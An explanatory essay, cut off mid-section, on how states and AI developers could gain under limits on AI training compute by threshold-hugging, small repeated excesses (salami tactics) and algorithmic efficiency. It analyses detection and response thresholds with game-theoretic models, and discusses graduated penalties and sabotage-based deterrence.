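# Salami tactics and threshold-hugging under limits on AI training

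## What a limit on AI training counts, and three ways to gain under it

Limits on AI training are rules, some in force and some only proposed, that restrict developers or impose duties on them based on how much computation they use to build an AI system. Those in force are reporting thresholds. A developer who exceeds one must declare the work, accept monitoring or take on extra duties. A cap goes further and prohibits training above a set amount of computation. Researchers who think very capable AI systems could escape human control or help people build weapons have drafted treaties under which states would adopt a common cap and check one another's compliance.

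Numerical limits encourage people to adjust their conduct to the number. Threshold-hugging means operating lawfully just below a limit to avoid what happens above it. Salami tactics, a phrase from Hungarian politics of the 1940s, are repeated small gains at a rival's expense, each too minor to provoke a serious response. A developer can also get a better system from the same amount of computation. How much such moves could weaken a cap depends partly on what the cap counts and partly on whether anyone would notice an excess and act on it.

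### Training compute

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts step by step until the model predicts its training data well. A language model's data come in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. The arithmetic needed for the adjustments is counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers that may have a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of these operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, compares that total to the distance a car has travelled, and the operations a chip performs per second to the car's speed. A few chips running for a long time can therefore reach the same total as many chips running briefly.

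Researchers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from counting operations. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations while the computer works out how to correct the parameter afterwards. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens:

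6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

This agrees with the figure of 3 × 10^23 that Pistillo and colleagues cite for the same model. The developer chooses both inputs before the run begins, so it knows roughly what the total will be. This helps a regulator who wants a declaration beforehand and, equally, a developer who wants to stop at 96 percent of a limit.

The total can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the share of that speed in actual use, and the running time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) works this out for sixteen H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that together cost around $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed in a low-precision number format, they need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and two years to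 perform 10^24. An inspector who knows which chips are in a building and how long they have run can calculate the most training that could have been done there, without relying on the developer's account.

### Why drafters limit compute when they care about capability

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley that advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every mental task. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that the limit would ideally apply to what a system can do, rather than to the compute used to train it. But nobody can establish a model's abilities until the model exists, and by then, in MIRI's view, it may be too late to contain it.

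Compute correlates reasonably well with capability, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Because it also tracks cost, a high threshold can exempt small companies and university groups. Outsiders could check a developer's compute by monitoring the chips, but this has mostly not been put into practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the approaches in the European Union, the United States and Britain, finds that all of them rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of confirming them.

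The weak part of the case for limiting compute is its correlation with capability, as MIRI concedes. Better data and algorithms often produce a model that outperforms one trained with more compute. Researchers understand the effect of compute in the main training phase fairly well, but much less well the effect of compute spent on later refinement or on letting the finished model work longer at a problem. They also have not settled every question about how to count compute. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that a threshold should serve as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and should come with a mechanism for updating it.

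That advice fits reporting thresholds better than caps. When a threshold catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time to evaluations. A cap has no later evaluation to correct its errors, so it forbids harmless work if set too low and permits dangerous runs if set too high.

### The main figures

| Source of the limit | Figure (FLOP) | What happens above it | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
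| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of "systemic risk", with duties such as evaluation and incident monitoring | Reporting threshold | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Duties to publish safety information and report serious incidents | Reporting threshold | In force |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | Prohibition of the training run | Cap | Proposal |
| Same draft | 10^23 | Prohibition of further training on an existing model | Cap on post-training | Proposal |
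| Same draft | 10^22 | Declaration, prior approval and monitoring | Reporting threshold | Proposal |

Developers may train as far above the European and Californian figures as they like, provided they take on the duties. The first working compute threshold came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

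Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, so the scale is easy to misread. The draft treaty would outlaw runs starting at a tenth of the size at which the European presumption begins. By the calculation above, GPT-3 used about a third of the compute allowed by the cap, so it would be legal under the draft, subject to approval and monitoring. All these figures concern training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for models already in use, finds that the EU Act and the revoked US order place no obligations on inference, the computation a finished model does to answer users.

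MIRI argues for a conservative cap of 10^24, well below the frontier, because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or a system that could carry out AI research on its own. Scaling laws relate compute to a model's error in predicting text, but they assume fixed algorithms and data quality, and a lower prediction error does not translate simply into practical abilities. Several well-known models from 2024 and 2025 lie a little above the cap: DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24, DeepSeek-R1 at 4 × 10^24 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at 5 × 10^24. A run at the cap would cost around a million dollars. MIRI imagined one to two years passing before the treaty took effect. The same compute would produce more capable models by then, and the low cap leaves some room for that. MIRI acknowledges that adopting 10^24 is a gamble that it will be too little for anyone to train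 a superintelligence with the methods that exist when the treaty begins.

The two lower figures have more practical origins. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10^22, so hobbyists would not cross that line by accident, and models of that size have so far looked innocuous. The post-training limit of 10^23 is meant to address models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025, and developers had released the parameters of many of them for anyone to copy. States cannot recall those copies or stop people from using them, but they may be able to stop large modifications by limiting further training.

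A low cap adds safety margin but makes prohibited runs harder to detect, since 100,000 chips working towards 10^26 FLOP attract far more notice than 1,000 chips working towards 10^24. The drafters chose to give this drawback little weight.

### Whether any states have agreed a cap

As of early December 2026, no states are known to have agreed a binding cap on training compute. Talks between the United States and China have dealt with other things. In September the two presidents agreed to set up a safety channel, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) records. By mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents had yet to start working. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

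The leaders then met in Shenzhen, where, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump has meanwhile said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

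Proposals inside the United States have become more ambitious, but none amounts to a treaty limit on compute, so any analysis of cheating on an international compute cap has to work from drafts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November that companies agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He gave neither a figure nor a date, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for US legislation with mandatory safety thresholds but rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence and plans to revive his bill in January (TechRadar, *Bernie Sanders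 pushes plan to ward off AI ‘catastrophe for humanity’*).

### The legal limit, the detection threshold and the response threshold

A cap on AI training involves three thresholds, which can be far apart. The legal limit is the number in the text. The detection threshold is the smallest excess that the other parties can reliably notice. The response threshold is the smallest excess that they are willing to punish or reverse.

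The gap between the legal limit and the detection threshold is widest for hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites reliably find data centres drawing more than about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues similarly judge that 100,000 chips are easy to find, 10,000 probably still fairly easy, 1,000 uncertain, and fewer than 100 quite difficult. At the speed they assume, a site with 1,000 H100s, which satellites may miss, would pass the cap of 10^24 operations in about twelve days, and a site with 100 would pass it in under four months.

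Besides satellites, states can use sales records, whistleblowers, interviews with technicians and intelligence work, and the draft treaty would move every cluster above sixteen H100s into a declared, monitored facility. It is hard to say how much this would close the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group that catalogues data centres from public sources, had identified the facilities that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and a determined government could do better, but hundreds of thousands to millions of chips had no known owner. Inside a declared facility, inspectors with access to the chips and the training code could notice far smaller excesses than any satellite could.

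The response threshold depends on politics. In the draft treaty, penalties for violators start with diplomacy and economic sanctions and can escalate to disrupting the work itself. Sanctions also hurt the state that imposes them, and a government that has just spent years negotiating a treaty may not want to risk it over a three percent overshoot that the other side will blame on a counting error.

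A state can exceed the cap by up to the detection threshold or the response threshold, whichever is higher, without facing a response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors can detect an excess of 2 percent but governments would act only on 10 percent. The state could then exceed the cap by almost 10 percent, and better instruments would not reduce that margin. If governments would punish any excess but measurement error hides everything below 5 percent, the margin is 5 percent, and better instruments would reduce it.

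### Three behaviours

Take the cap of 10^24 and a developer who wants as capable a model as possible.

The developer can train a model with 20 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, this takes 9.6 × 10^23 operations, or 96 percent of the cap. This is threshold-hugging, and it breaks no rule if the developer has declared the run and obtained approval. A developer can also hug the lower reporting threshold. The draft treaty requires no report below 10^22 operations, so the monitors would not see a run of 9 × 10^21. In one sense, a developer who hugs the cap is doing what the drafters asked, since it stays under the number they picked. Any harm comes from a badly chosen number or from a developer who uses many small unreported runs to prepare something larger.

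Small repeated excesses are different in law, because each one is a violation. Suppose a state runs a training job at 1.04 × 10^24, four percent over the cap, and its rivals let it pass. If each later job is four percent larger than the last, the tenth reaches about 1.48 × 10^24, nearly 50 percent over the cap, although each increase was the same four percent that the rivals had already tolerated. Salami tactics of this kind depend on the gap between the legal limit and the response threshold, and on rivals who judge each run against the previous one. If the rivals measured every run against the original cap, the excess would soon be too large to tolerate. A developer might also split one large run into pieces, each below the cap, and train the same model through all of them. Whether that breaks the rule depends on whether the pieces must be added together, and legal texts differ on this.

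In the remaining behaviour, the developer improves its methods and leaves compute unchanged. A year after the run at 9.6 × 10^23, it repeats the run at the same size with cleaner data and a better algorithm, and gets a more capable model. This is a gain in algorithmic efficiency, which means that a given level of capability requires less compute. If efficiency has tripled in that year, which is at the low end of the estimates in the literature, the new model performs like one that would earlier have taken about 2.9 × 10^24 operations. Researchers call this larger number effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. No compute cap forbids this increase. On these figures, one year of better methods adds far more than ten rounds of four-percent cheating, and the developer runs no risk of being caught breaking the cap.

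*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. It bases this on a measure it describes as preliminary, the fraction of a catalogue of past innovations that would have fitted under various hypothetical caps. This is why the draft treaty restricts research separately and limits monitored runs to a list of approved techniques. Under those clauses, the developer with the better algorithm could be violating the research rules, which are much harder to verify than a count of operations.

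Without effective research rules, a fixed cap permits more capability every year. Barnett (2026), a co-author of the draft treaty, describes two consequences in *The Closing Window*. Once a dangerous model fits under the cap, the parties have to lower the cap. And as the compute needed for such a model keeps falling, small unmonitored clusters become able to train it, and lowering the cap does not by itself stop them. The draft does allow quick reductions, since the head of its technical body may change the thresholds immediately when delay would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the treaty's executive council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto the change.

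## Strategic theory of gaining ground in small steps

Cold War theorists worked out much of what we know about rivals who advance a little at a time. Their stock example is a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling (1966) describes the child sitting on the bank and putting his feet in, since he is not yet "in" the water. When nobody objects, he stands up, and no more of him is wet than before. He starts wading at the same depth, then goes a little deeper, arguing that it averages out as he goes back and forth. Before long, his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

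### Why commitments have a floor

The parents would have stopped a child who dashed into deep water, but they never find the moment to stop one who wades in little by little. The economist Thomas Schelling thought governments were in the same position. Every promise to resist, he wrote, has "some threshold below which the commitment is just not operative", and usually nobody knows exactly where that threshold is.

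He gives several reasons. Nobody can define a commitment in every detail. Enforcing one is a burden, so even people who guard their rights jealously will overlook a minor breach. Some breaches are also accidents. A lorry blocking the road may really have broken down, and no government starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across its border. A rival can therefore test a commitment with an excuse ready. If it meets resistance, it calls the incident a mistake and withdraws without losing face. Otherwise it repeats the act on a larger scale and treats the earlier incident as a precedent.

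A training run four percent over a compute cap is much like that lorry, because the state can blame a counting error, and sometimes the excuse will be true. Schelling adds that small steps work best where no sharp difference in kind separates a minor transgression from a major one, and compute varies almost continuously.

A rival that acts late also has a harder task. Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which aims to keep someone from starting, from compellence, which aims to make someone act. A demand to stop is simple, but a demand to go back has to specify how far and by when. Before a prohibited training run, the other parties need only say that they will respond if it happens. Afterwards, they have to decide what remedy to demand. The violator could delete the model, but it would have to prove that no copies remain, and its researchers would keep whatever they had learned.

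Schelling thought that salami tactics sometimes fail. The Soviet Union tried them in Cuba until the United States reacted, and the Korean War may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would fall below the American threshold. When the limits of a commitment are vague, he suggested that a government build a reputation for being occasionally unreasonable. If it cannot set up a reliable response to every violation, it can respond to some at random.

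If a small excess gains the violator 1 unit and a punishment would set it back 20, the other side needs to punish only slightly more than one excess in twenty for the violator to lose on average. A threat that works never has to be carried out, but when one fails, the government must bear the full burden of a response over something trivial, and the violator will expect it to reconsider. Schelling himself doubted that a government with a responsible image could keep looking impulsive indefinitely. Parties to a treaty also need the other side to keep admitting inspectors, and a punishment that looks arbitrary gives it a reason to stop.

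### Four weaknesses of a red line, and how a cap fares

A red line is a limit backed by a threat to act if the other side crosses it. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, describes crises as contests over such lines. One state looks for something it can take without openly attacking, and its opponent tries to draw lines that leave nothing it can take that way. Altman collected the seizures of territory by fait accompli since 1918 and found that two-thirds targeted a geographical grey area, such as an ambiguous stretch of border or an island between two countries.

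In his theory, a line attracts these moves when it is arbitrary, imprecise, incomplete or unverifiable. *Red lines in nuclear nonproliferation* (Altman and Miller, 2017) applies the theory to limits on nuclear programmes. A compute cap has all four weaknesses, though to very different degrees.

A cap of 10^24 operations on training runs is arbitrary in the sense that nothing distinguishes it from nearby values. Models don't change abruptly at that point, so a run of 1.04 × 10^24 produces much the same system as a run at the cap. A ban on nuclear tests is not arbitrary in this sense, because everyone can tell a test from no test. The cap's round number helps a little, because it makes the first crossing stand out. Once the parties have let that crossing pass, they have no obvious place to object before 10^25.

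Imprecision is easier to fix. The number is exact, but people can disagree about what counts toward it, for instance whether to include abandoned runs. Drafters can settle most of these questions with definitions.

A line is incomplete if it leaves open another route to the same end. A policy against nuclear weapons that concentrated on reactors and on extracting plutonium from their fuel would leave a state free to enrich uranium. Under a compute cap, developers could still advance through better algorithms and data. This looks like the most serious of the four weaknesses, because stricter enforcement of the cap would not close that route.

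Others can verify compliance with the cap much more easily in a declared facility that admits inspectors than in a hidden cluster.

Despite these weaknesses, the repeated taking of territory in peacetime is rare, as Altman and Miller observe. They list only seven sets of cases since 1918, including Germany in the 1930s and the Spratly Islands over several decades. Perhaps victims tend to react after the first slice or two, or perhaps states prefer one larger grab.

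Some victims react immediately. In 1999 Pakistani troops occupied positions on the Indian side of the Line of Control at Kargil without overt force. India began using force as soon as it detected them, and Pakistan lost the ground, partly because of American diplomacy. South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* uses the case to argue that Altman's account fits poorly where both sides are quick to fight. The response threshold therefore depends on which two states are involved, and a treaty's text alone cannot set it.

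### The rival's choice to accept or retaliate

*Salami Tactics* (Maass 2021) models the idea as two decisions by two states in a lasting rivalry, where each counts the other's gain as its own loss. The first state decides whether to change the situation without its rival's consent, keeping the change small enough not to provoke major retaliation. The rival, not knowing what the first state intends to do next, then either accepts the new situation or takes losses of its own to punish the first state and perhaps reverse the change. Because this retaliation need not be military, the model fits treaty enforcement better than models that offer only surrender or war.

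The rival retaliates when the influence it expects to save, now and later, is worth more than the cost of retaliating. As a formula:

retaliate if p × (present loss + expected later losses) > cost of retaliating

Here p is the chance that retaliation works. A state planning a small step wants the left side low and the right side high, and Maass derives five conditions that favour the step: the rival would lose a lot by retaliating, the step is hard to reverse, it is easy to take, the rival does not fear many more steps, and the state expects the step to open the way to further gains.

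Several of these conditions would hold under a compute cap. A country that retaliates against a large, nuclear-armed trading partner risks serious harm to itself. A trained model is hard to take back, since anyone holding its parameters can copy them. The step is also very cheap, since adding four percent to a million-dollar run costs about $40,000.

The condition about fear fits less well, because states would sign such a treaty out of fear of what advanced AI could do and would presumably watch one another for patterns. Maass notes that expansionist states respond to such suspicion by describing their aims as limited or by blaming private citizens. A government whose AI developers are private companies could readily make the second excuse.

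The remaining condition, expected further gains, can reveal the violator's plan. Four percent more compute gives almost no advantage by itself, too little to justify risking a violation. A rational rival should therefore conclude that the excess is either an error or the first in a series of violations. Maass warns that the larger ambition appears clearer as the steps become more frequent and brazen.

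### How many steps justify a response

Suppose each step reduces the rival's security by 2 units, on whatever scale the rival uses, and responding reduces it by 10. Suppose also that a response can only prevent later steps, not undo the one just taken.

A single step with nothing to follow is not worth answering. If a response would surely stop all later steps, it saves 2 units for each of them, so it pays once the rival expects more than five. If it succeeds only half the time, each expected step is worth 1 unit to prevent, and the rival has to expect more than ten. The general condition is:

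expected later steps > cost of responding ÷ (chance of success × loss per step)

With a one-in-five chance of success the figure is 25.

Waiting for certainty can make a response no longer worthwhile. A rival that correctly expects eight more steps, each a loss of 2, can give up 10 now on a sure remedy and avoid losing 16. If it first lets three steps pass to be certain, the remaining five would add up to a loss of 10, so a response only breaks even. After a fourth step, accepting each remaining one is the sensible choice, and the rival ends up losing all 16, even though waiting was the only decision that looks foolish in hindsight.

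Real governments do not know how many steps are coming. If the rival thinks each step has a probability r of leading to another, it expects r ÷ (1 − r) more steps. This exceeds five only if r is above 83 percent, and ten only if r is above 91 percent. The rival must therefore be quite sure the violator is determined before it acts, so a violator gains from seeming careless or undecided.

The number of victims also affects whether a response is worthwhile. If ten states each lose 2 units from every step and one response still costs 10, preventing a single further step saves the group 20, so the response is worthwhile. A state acting alone would respond only if it expected to prevent more than five further steps. An agreement to share the cost of enforcement can therefore lower the response threshold without any improvement in detection.

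Ten successive 26 percent increases in compute would multiply the total about tenfold (1.26^10 ≈ 10), taking a violator from the draft treaty's cap to the level at which Europe presumes systemic risk. A rival whose responses work half the time never has a clear reason to respond during a campaign of that length.

If the damage to the rival depends on the proportional increase in compute, taking smaller steps does not reduce the total damage. If a 26 percent step does 2 units of damage, a 4 percent step does about a third of a unit. The violator then needs 59 steps instead of 10 to reach a tenfold increase, but the total damage is still 20 units. Smaller steps do make the violation easier to conceal, because each one lies closer to the measurement error and the rival takes longer to recognise a campaign.

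### When each gain also strengthens the violator

So far, the rival has lost the same amount at every step. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996, conference draft) studies a harder case, in which each loss also weakens the loser for the next round. Two states divide a territory. In every period the first state announces a division, and the second accepts it or goes to war, which eliminates one of them. The first state's chance of winning a war depends on the share of territory it held in the previous period. The second state can therefore fight at once at the existing odds, or accept the division and risk worse odds in the next period. Both states know everything relevant, including the costs of war.

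The first state demands exactly as much as leaves the second indifferent between fighting now and accepting:

[1 − p(old share)] ÷ (1 − δ) − c = u(1 − x) + δ × {[1 − p(x)] ÷ (1 − δ) − c}

The left side is the second state's value from fighting immediately. The right side is its value from keeping its remaining share for one period and then having the option to fight at the new odds. Here x is the first state's new share, p is its chance of winning, δ is the weight a state gives to the next period relative to this one, c is the second state's cost of war, and u is the value the second state places on what it keeps.

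Fearon proves that war does not occur in this game if neither state is risk-seeking, the territory is finely divisible, and the odds of winning a war change smoothly with the territory a state holds. Instead, territory changes hands through a series of small concessions. How the series ends depends on how strongly territory affects those odds.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Let δ be 0.9 and c be 2, where holding the whole territory for one period is worth 1, and let u equal the share held. If the chance of winning simply equals the share of territory, the equation reduces to:

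x = old share + c × (1 − δ)^2 = old share + 0.02

The first state takes another two percent of the territory every period. It starts with half and has all of it after 25 periods, and the second state would not have done better by fighting at any point.

With the same costs and patience, but with the odds of war even as long as the first state holds between 20 and 90 percent of the territory, the first state demands 70 percent immediately and then stops. The second state would fight rather than accept less than 30 percent, and giving up territory has not weakened it. Fearon finds this stable division when gains have little effect on the military odds. When gains have a large effect, the side that starts ahead eliminates the other completely or nearly so.

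In a dispute over AI, the violator gains capability rather than territory. If somewhat better systems would make a state noticeably harder to punish, for example by strengthening its cyber defences or speeding up its research, each breach that others tolerate makes the next one easier. Otherwise, the violator's advance should stop at the point where the others prefer to respond.

In Fearon's model, war becomes possible when a further gain would sharply shift the odds of winning. His example is a river or mountain range whose far bank gives an army a sudden advantage. The weaker state may fight to keep its rival from crossing, because the rival cannot credibly promise to make no further demands once it is across. An AI system that could disable an opponent's weapons or take over AI research might give a similar advantage. The parties to a cap on AI training could then tolerate many small excesses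 and still face a violent crisis over the one that would produce such a system, if they recognized it in time.

### When the rival sees only a noisy signal

States in Fearon's model see every demand exactly, but inspectors of AI training would not. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky 2022) models bargaining in which demands are seen imperfectly. A claimant takes a share x of a surplus worth 1, and the responder sees only a noisy signal of x. Higher signals suggest larger claims, but any claim could produce any signal. The responder then either accepts, which leaves it with 1 − x, or starts a conflict that leaves both with nothing. The claimant can take more than the whole surplus (x > 1), in which case a responder who knew x would rather fight.

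In the single-round equilibrium with the least conflict, the claimant takes exactly 1. The responder accepts if the signal falls below a cutoff and fights if it lies above. It has to fight sometimes, because if it always accepted, the claimant would take more than 1 and the responder would no longer want to accept. Conflict therefore breaks out with some probability even though both sides know each other's preferences perfectly.

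The claimant chooses its claim x to maximise x × F(cutoff | x), where F is the probability that the signal stays below the responder's cutoff. The cutoff must make x = 1 the claimant's best choice. If the error in the signal follows a bell curve, conflict then occurs about 4.5 percent of the time when the standard deviation is a tenth of the surplus, and about 30 percent when it is half the surplus. Better measurement makes conflict rarer, but in this single round it does not reduce the claim.

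Repeating the interaction can reduce the claim, depending on whether the claimant also sees the signal. If both sides see a sufficiently accurate signal, the responder can hold the claimant to less than the whole surplus by enforcing a cutoff. If a reading crosses the cutoff and the responder lets it pass, both sides know it, and with some probability this leads to permanent conflict. This risk gives the responder a reason to enforce the cutoff even when overlooking one violation would be easier.

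This mechanism fails if only the responder sees the signal. The responder can then ignore a bad reading without consequences, because the claimant never learns of it. As long as the responder gains something from the relationship, it prefers to accept any reading, and a claimant who understands this takes everything. Wolitzky proves that deterrence is impossible under private signals for a large class of strategies, though not for all. But conflict can become very rare when the players are patient.

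The model, though not specific to AI, bears on how a treaty should handle its measurements. Readings from a declared data centre that go to the inspected state and its rivals at the same time would act as a public signal. A report from an informer inside a company would be private, and a government that wanted to avoid a quarrel could keep it secret and not act on it. Intelligence services have good reasons to protect their sources, but what they learn in secret may deter less than a cruder instrument whose readings everyone can see.

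Wolitzky also considers conflicts that nobody can end once they have begun. The probability that conflict has started then approaches certainty over time. A treaty whose only penalty was its own collapse would face much the same problem, since a bad reading would eventually bring it down.

Jean Tirole, a French economist, showed in 2016 that the intuition behind the child at the water's edge can be wrong when the side making demands is uncertain about the responder. In his model, one side makes repeated demands, and the other can quit for good whenever it chooses. The best strategy is to pick the demand that would be best in a single round and repeat it unchanged, because raising it later involves the same trade-off between extracting more and driving the other side away.

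Gieczewski (2023), in *Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship*, a paper marked preliminary, finds that small disturbances can overturn this. In the model, the receiving side's tolerance varies a little from period to period, and the demanding side cannot see the variation. A slight increase in the demand then ends the relationship only if the receiver was already close to its limit and is also having a bad period. Each is unlikely, so halving a small increase halves the gain but cuts the risk to about a quarter. The demanding side therefore keeps finding one more small step worthwhile. In the simplest version, where the receiver cares only about the present, the steps continue until the receiver inevitably quits.

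Governments' tolerance does vary in this way, with elections and other crises. Gieczewski's violator takes a series of small risks, each sensible given the last, and eventually one of them wrecks the agreement, though the violator never planned to.

### Deterring AI projects by threat of sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of a negotiated cap. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the great powers are already close to what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which they compare to nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly degrade its training runs, launch cyberattacks against it or, at the extreme, strike its data centres. The reasoning is that if the state loses control of its system, everyone is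 in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate the others.

Critics object that the red lines are unclear and that AI progress is gradual. Nobody has said what separates an aggressive bid for dominance from ordinary commercial development, and when progress comes through a series of modest improvements, there is no particular day on which to attack. In Altman's terms, the line is both imprecise and arbitrary. The same difficulty arises in the worked example, where a state that bombed a data centre in a nuclear-armed country would lose far more than 10 units, and no single improvement would justify that loss.

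Hendrycks and colleagues class defining escalation thresholds as a "wicked" problem, one that has no clean technical solution and needs continual adjustment. Among other measures, they recommend clearly communicated ladders of escalation, more transparency about data centres, and building those centres far from cities.

The ladder is a partial answer. If a state would lose 2 units from a rival's step but only 1 from spoiling the training run, the step becomes worth preventing, even if the state expects no others. Sabotage during training also stops the step before it is complete, so the saboteur does not have to force the rival to reverse it.

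A defender of the scheme can also cite Schelling's point that uncertainty about a commitment can deter encroachment as well as invite it. A state that does not know where its rival will react may keep well away from the danger zone. But this requires the state to believe that its rival will react somewhere, and it would come to doubt that after a long run of improvements that drew no response.

Deterrence can survive gradual progress. In Fearon's model, smooth changes can end in a stable division if they do little to shift the balance of power. The serious case for sabotage rests on the risk of a jump to decisive superiority. Such a jump would be a natural red line, which ordinary progress lacks, if rivals could see it coming. But if it comes during a series of similar-looking improvements, they may tolerate it because they tolerated the earlier ones.

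Wolitzky's result on private signals points to a drawback of low-risk responses such as covert sabotage. A developer whose training run fails may blame a faulty chip. Sabotage delays that run, but it deters the next one only if the developer knows what happened and why, and telling the developer removes the secrecy that kept the risk low. The critics' objection therefore seems strong against threatened strikes and weaker against covert sabotage, provided that nobody expects the sabotage to work as a warning. An agreed cap would help with the other half of the problem by setting a specific number at which the threat applies.

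### Penalties agreed in advance

The draft treaty's penalties are also graduated, from diplomacy up to disrupting the prohibited work, so governments can respond to a violation without taking the most drastic step. But each time, they must still choose a response, and they face the same temptations to let a small excess go.

A schedule that sets a penalty for each size of excess would make more of these decisions in advance. Suppose every percentage point over the cap is worth 1 unit to the violator and inspectors catch half of all excesses. A penalty of more than 2 units per point then makes cheating unprofitable at every size. A single severe penalty would deter just as well in theory, but governments would hesitate to impose it for an excess of one percent, and the violator would know that.

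The form of the penalty matters as much as its size, because the response threshold depends on how much the response hurts those who impose it. Trade sanctions hurt both sides, so parties could instead deduct a multiple of the excess from the violator's next permitted run, or hold up its deliveries of new chips. Schelling describes a successful use of such pressure in 1945, when French forces had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied policy. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more supplies until it withdrew, and made no attempt to expel it. The army depended completely on those supplies. A state that made its own chips would be far less exposed to such pressure than France was.

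A known weakness of proportional penalties is that a violator may choose to accept them in exchange for the gain. A rich government might willingly accept a penalty of 2 units per point if its gain was underestimated. Penalties that rise faster than the excess can guard against this. They should also be based on how far each run exceeds the original cap, not the previous run, which removes the advantage of moving gradually.

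Because all measurements have some error, automatic penalties will sometimes hit a state that has done nothing wrong. These mistakes are bearable if small readings bring small penalties and the parties can lift the penalties afterwards. Honest governments would probably accept a modest deduction after a disputed reading more readily than a sanction chosen at random to keep them nervous. Schelling's unpredictability is more useful for deciding which sites to inspect. A violator then cannot tell whether its next excess will fall in an inspected run, but the penalty for getting caught stays known and proportionate.

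Writing the schedule of penalties in advance would achieve little if applying it required the consent of both the United States and China, as lasting changes to the draft's thresholds do, because a violator could block its own punishment. Letting the technical body apply minor penalties by itself would avoid this veto, but both countries would have to accept those penalties from officials they do not control.

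Little research exists to guide the design. Altman and Miller wrote in 2017 that they hoped their article would prompt work on how incremental punishments relate to incremental violations. Iran's stepwise breaches of its nuclear agreement, which began in 2019, are one real case.

### The unknown size of the payoffs

The numbers above are invented, and the conclusions depend on them. The ratio of 2 to 10 made a single step not worth answering. Suppose instead that each step had a one in a thousand chance of producing a system that escaped human control, and that the rival counted that disaster as a loss of 50,000 units. The expected loss from one step would be 50 units, so the rival should respond to the first excess. A government that thought the cap far too cautious might estimate the same loss at close to zero and ignore excesses indefinitely. Game theory can show what follows from either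 belief, but not which belief is correct.

The violator's payoff is just as uncertain, and could even be negative. The models of Maass and Fearon concern things that both sides want, such as land or influence, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A state that trained an uncontrollable system would harm itself along with everyone else. If its leaders believed this, they would have little wish to move towards the danger, even in small steps, and most breaches of the limits would be honest mistakes. If they believed that the danger was exaggerated, or that a rival was about to train such a system first, they would behave much more like the states in the models.

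Researchers cannot yet estimate the missing values from history, because no state has ever been under a binding compute cap. The records of land seizures cover how governments react to losses they can see on a map, but a slightly larger training run causes no comparably visible change. The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker. In practice, a company might exceed the cap for commercial reasons before its government knew, and the government would then have to decide whether to punish the company or defend it.

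## Statistical models of detecting many small excesses

Before a rival can decide whether to respond to a small excess, its inspectors must distinguish it from error in their own measurements. Suppose a state declares how much computation a data centre performs each month, and the true amount is 4 percent higher. The inspectors' readings scatter around the true amount with a standard deviation of 10 percent, so about a third of the readings differ from the true amount by more than 10 percent. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any others.

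### The cost of a stricter alarm

With errors of this kind, half of all readings from an honest state exceed its declaration. Inspectors who accused the state each time would do so every other month, so they set an alarm line some way above the declared amount and don't act on readings below it.

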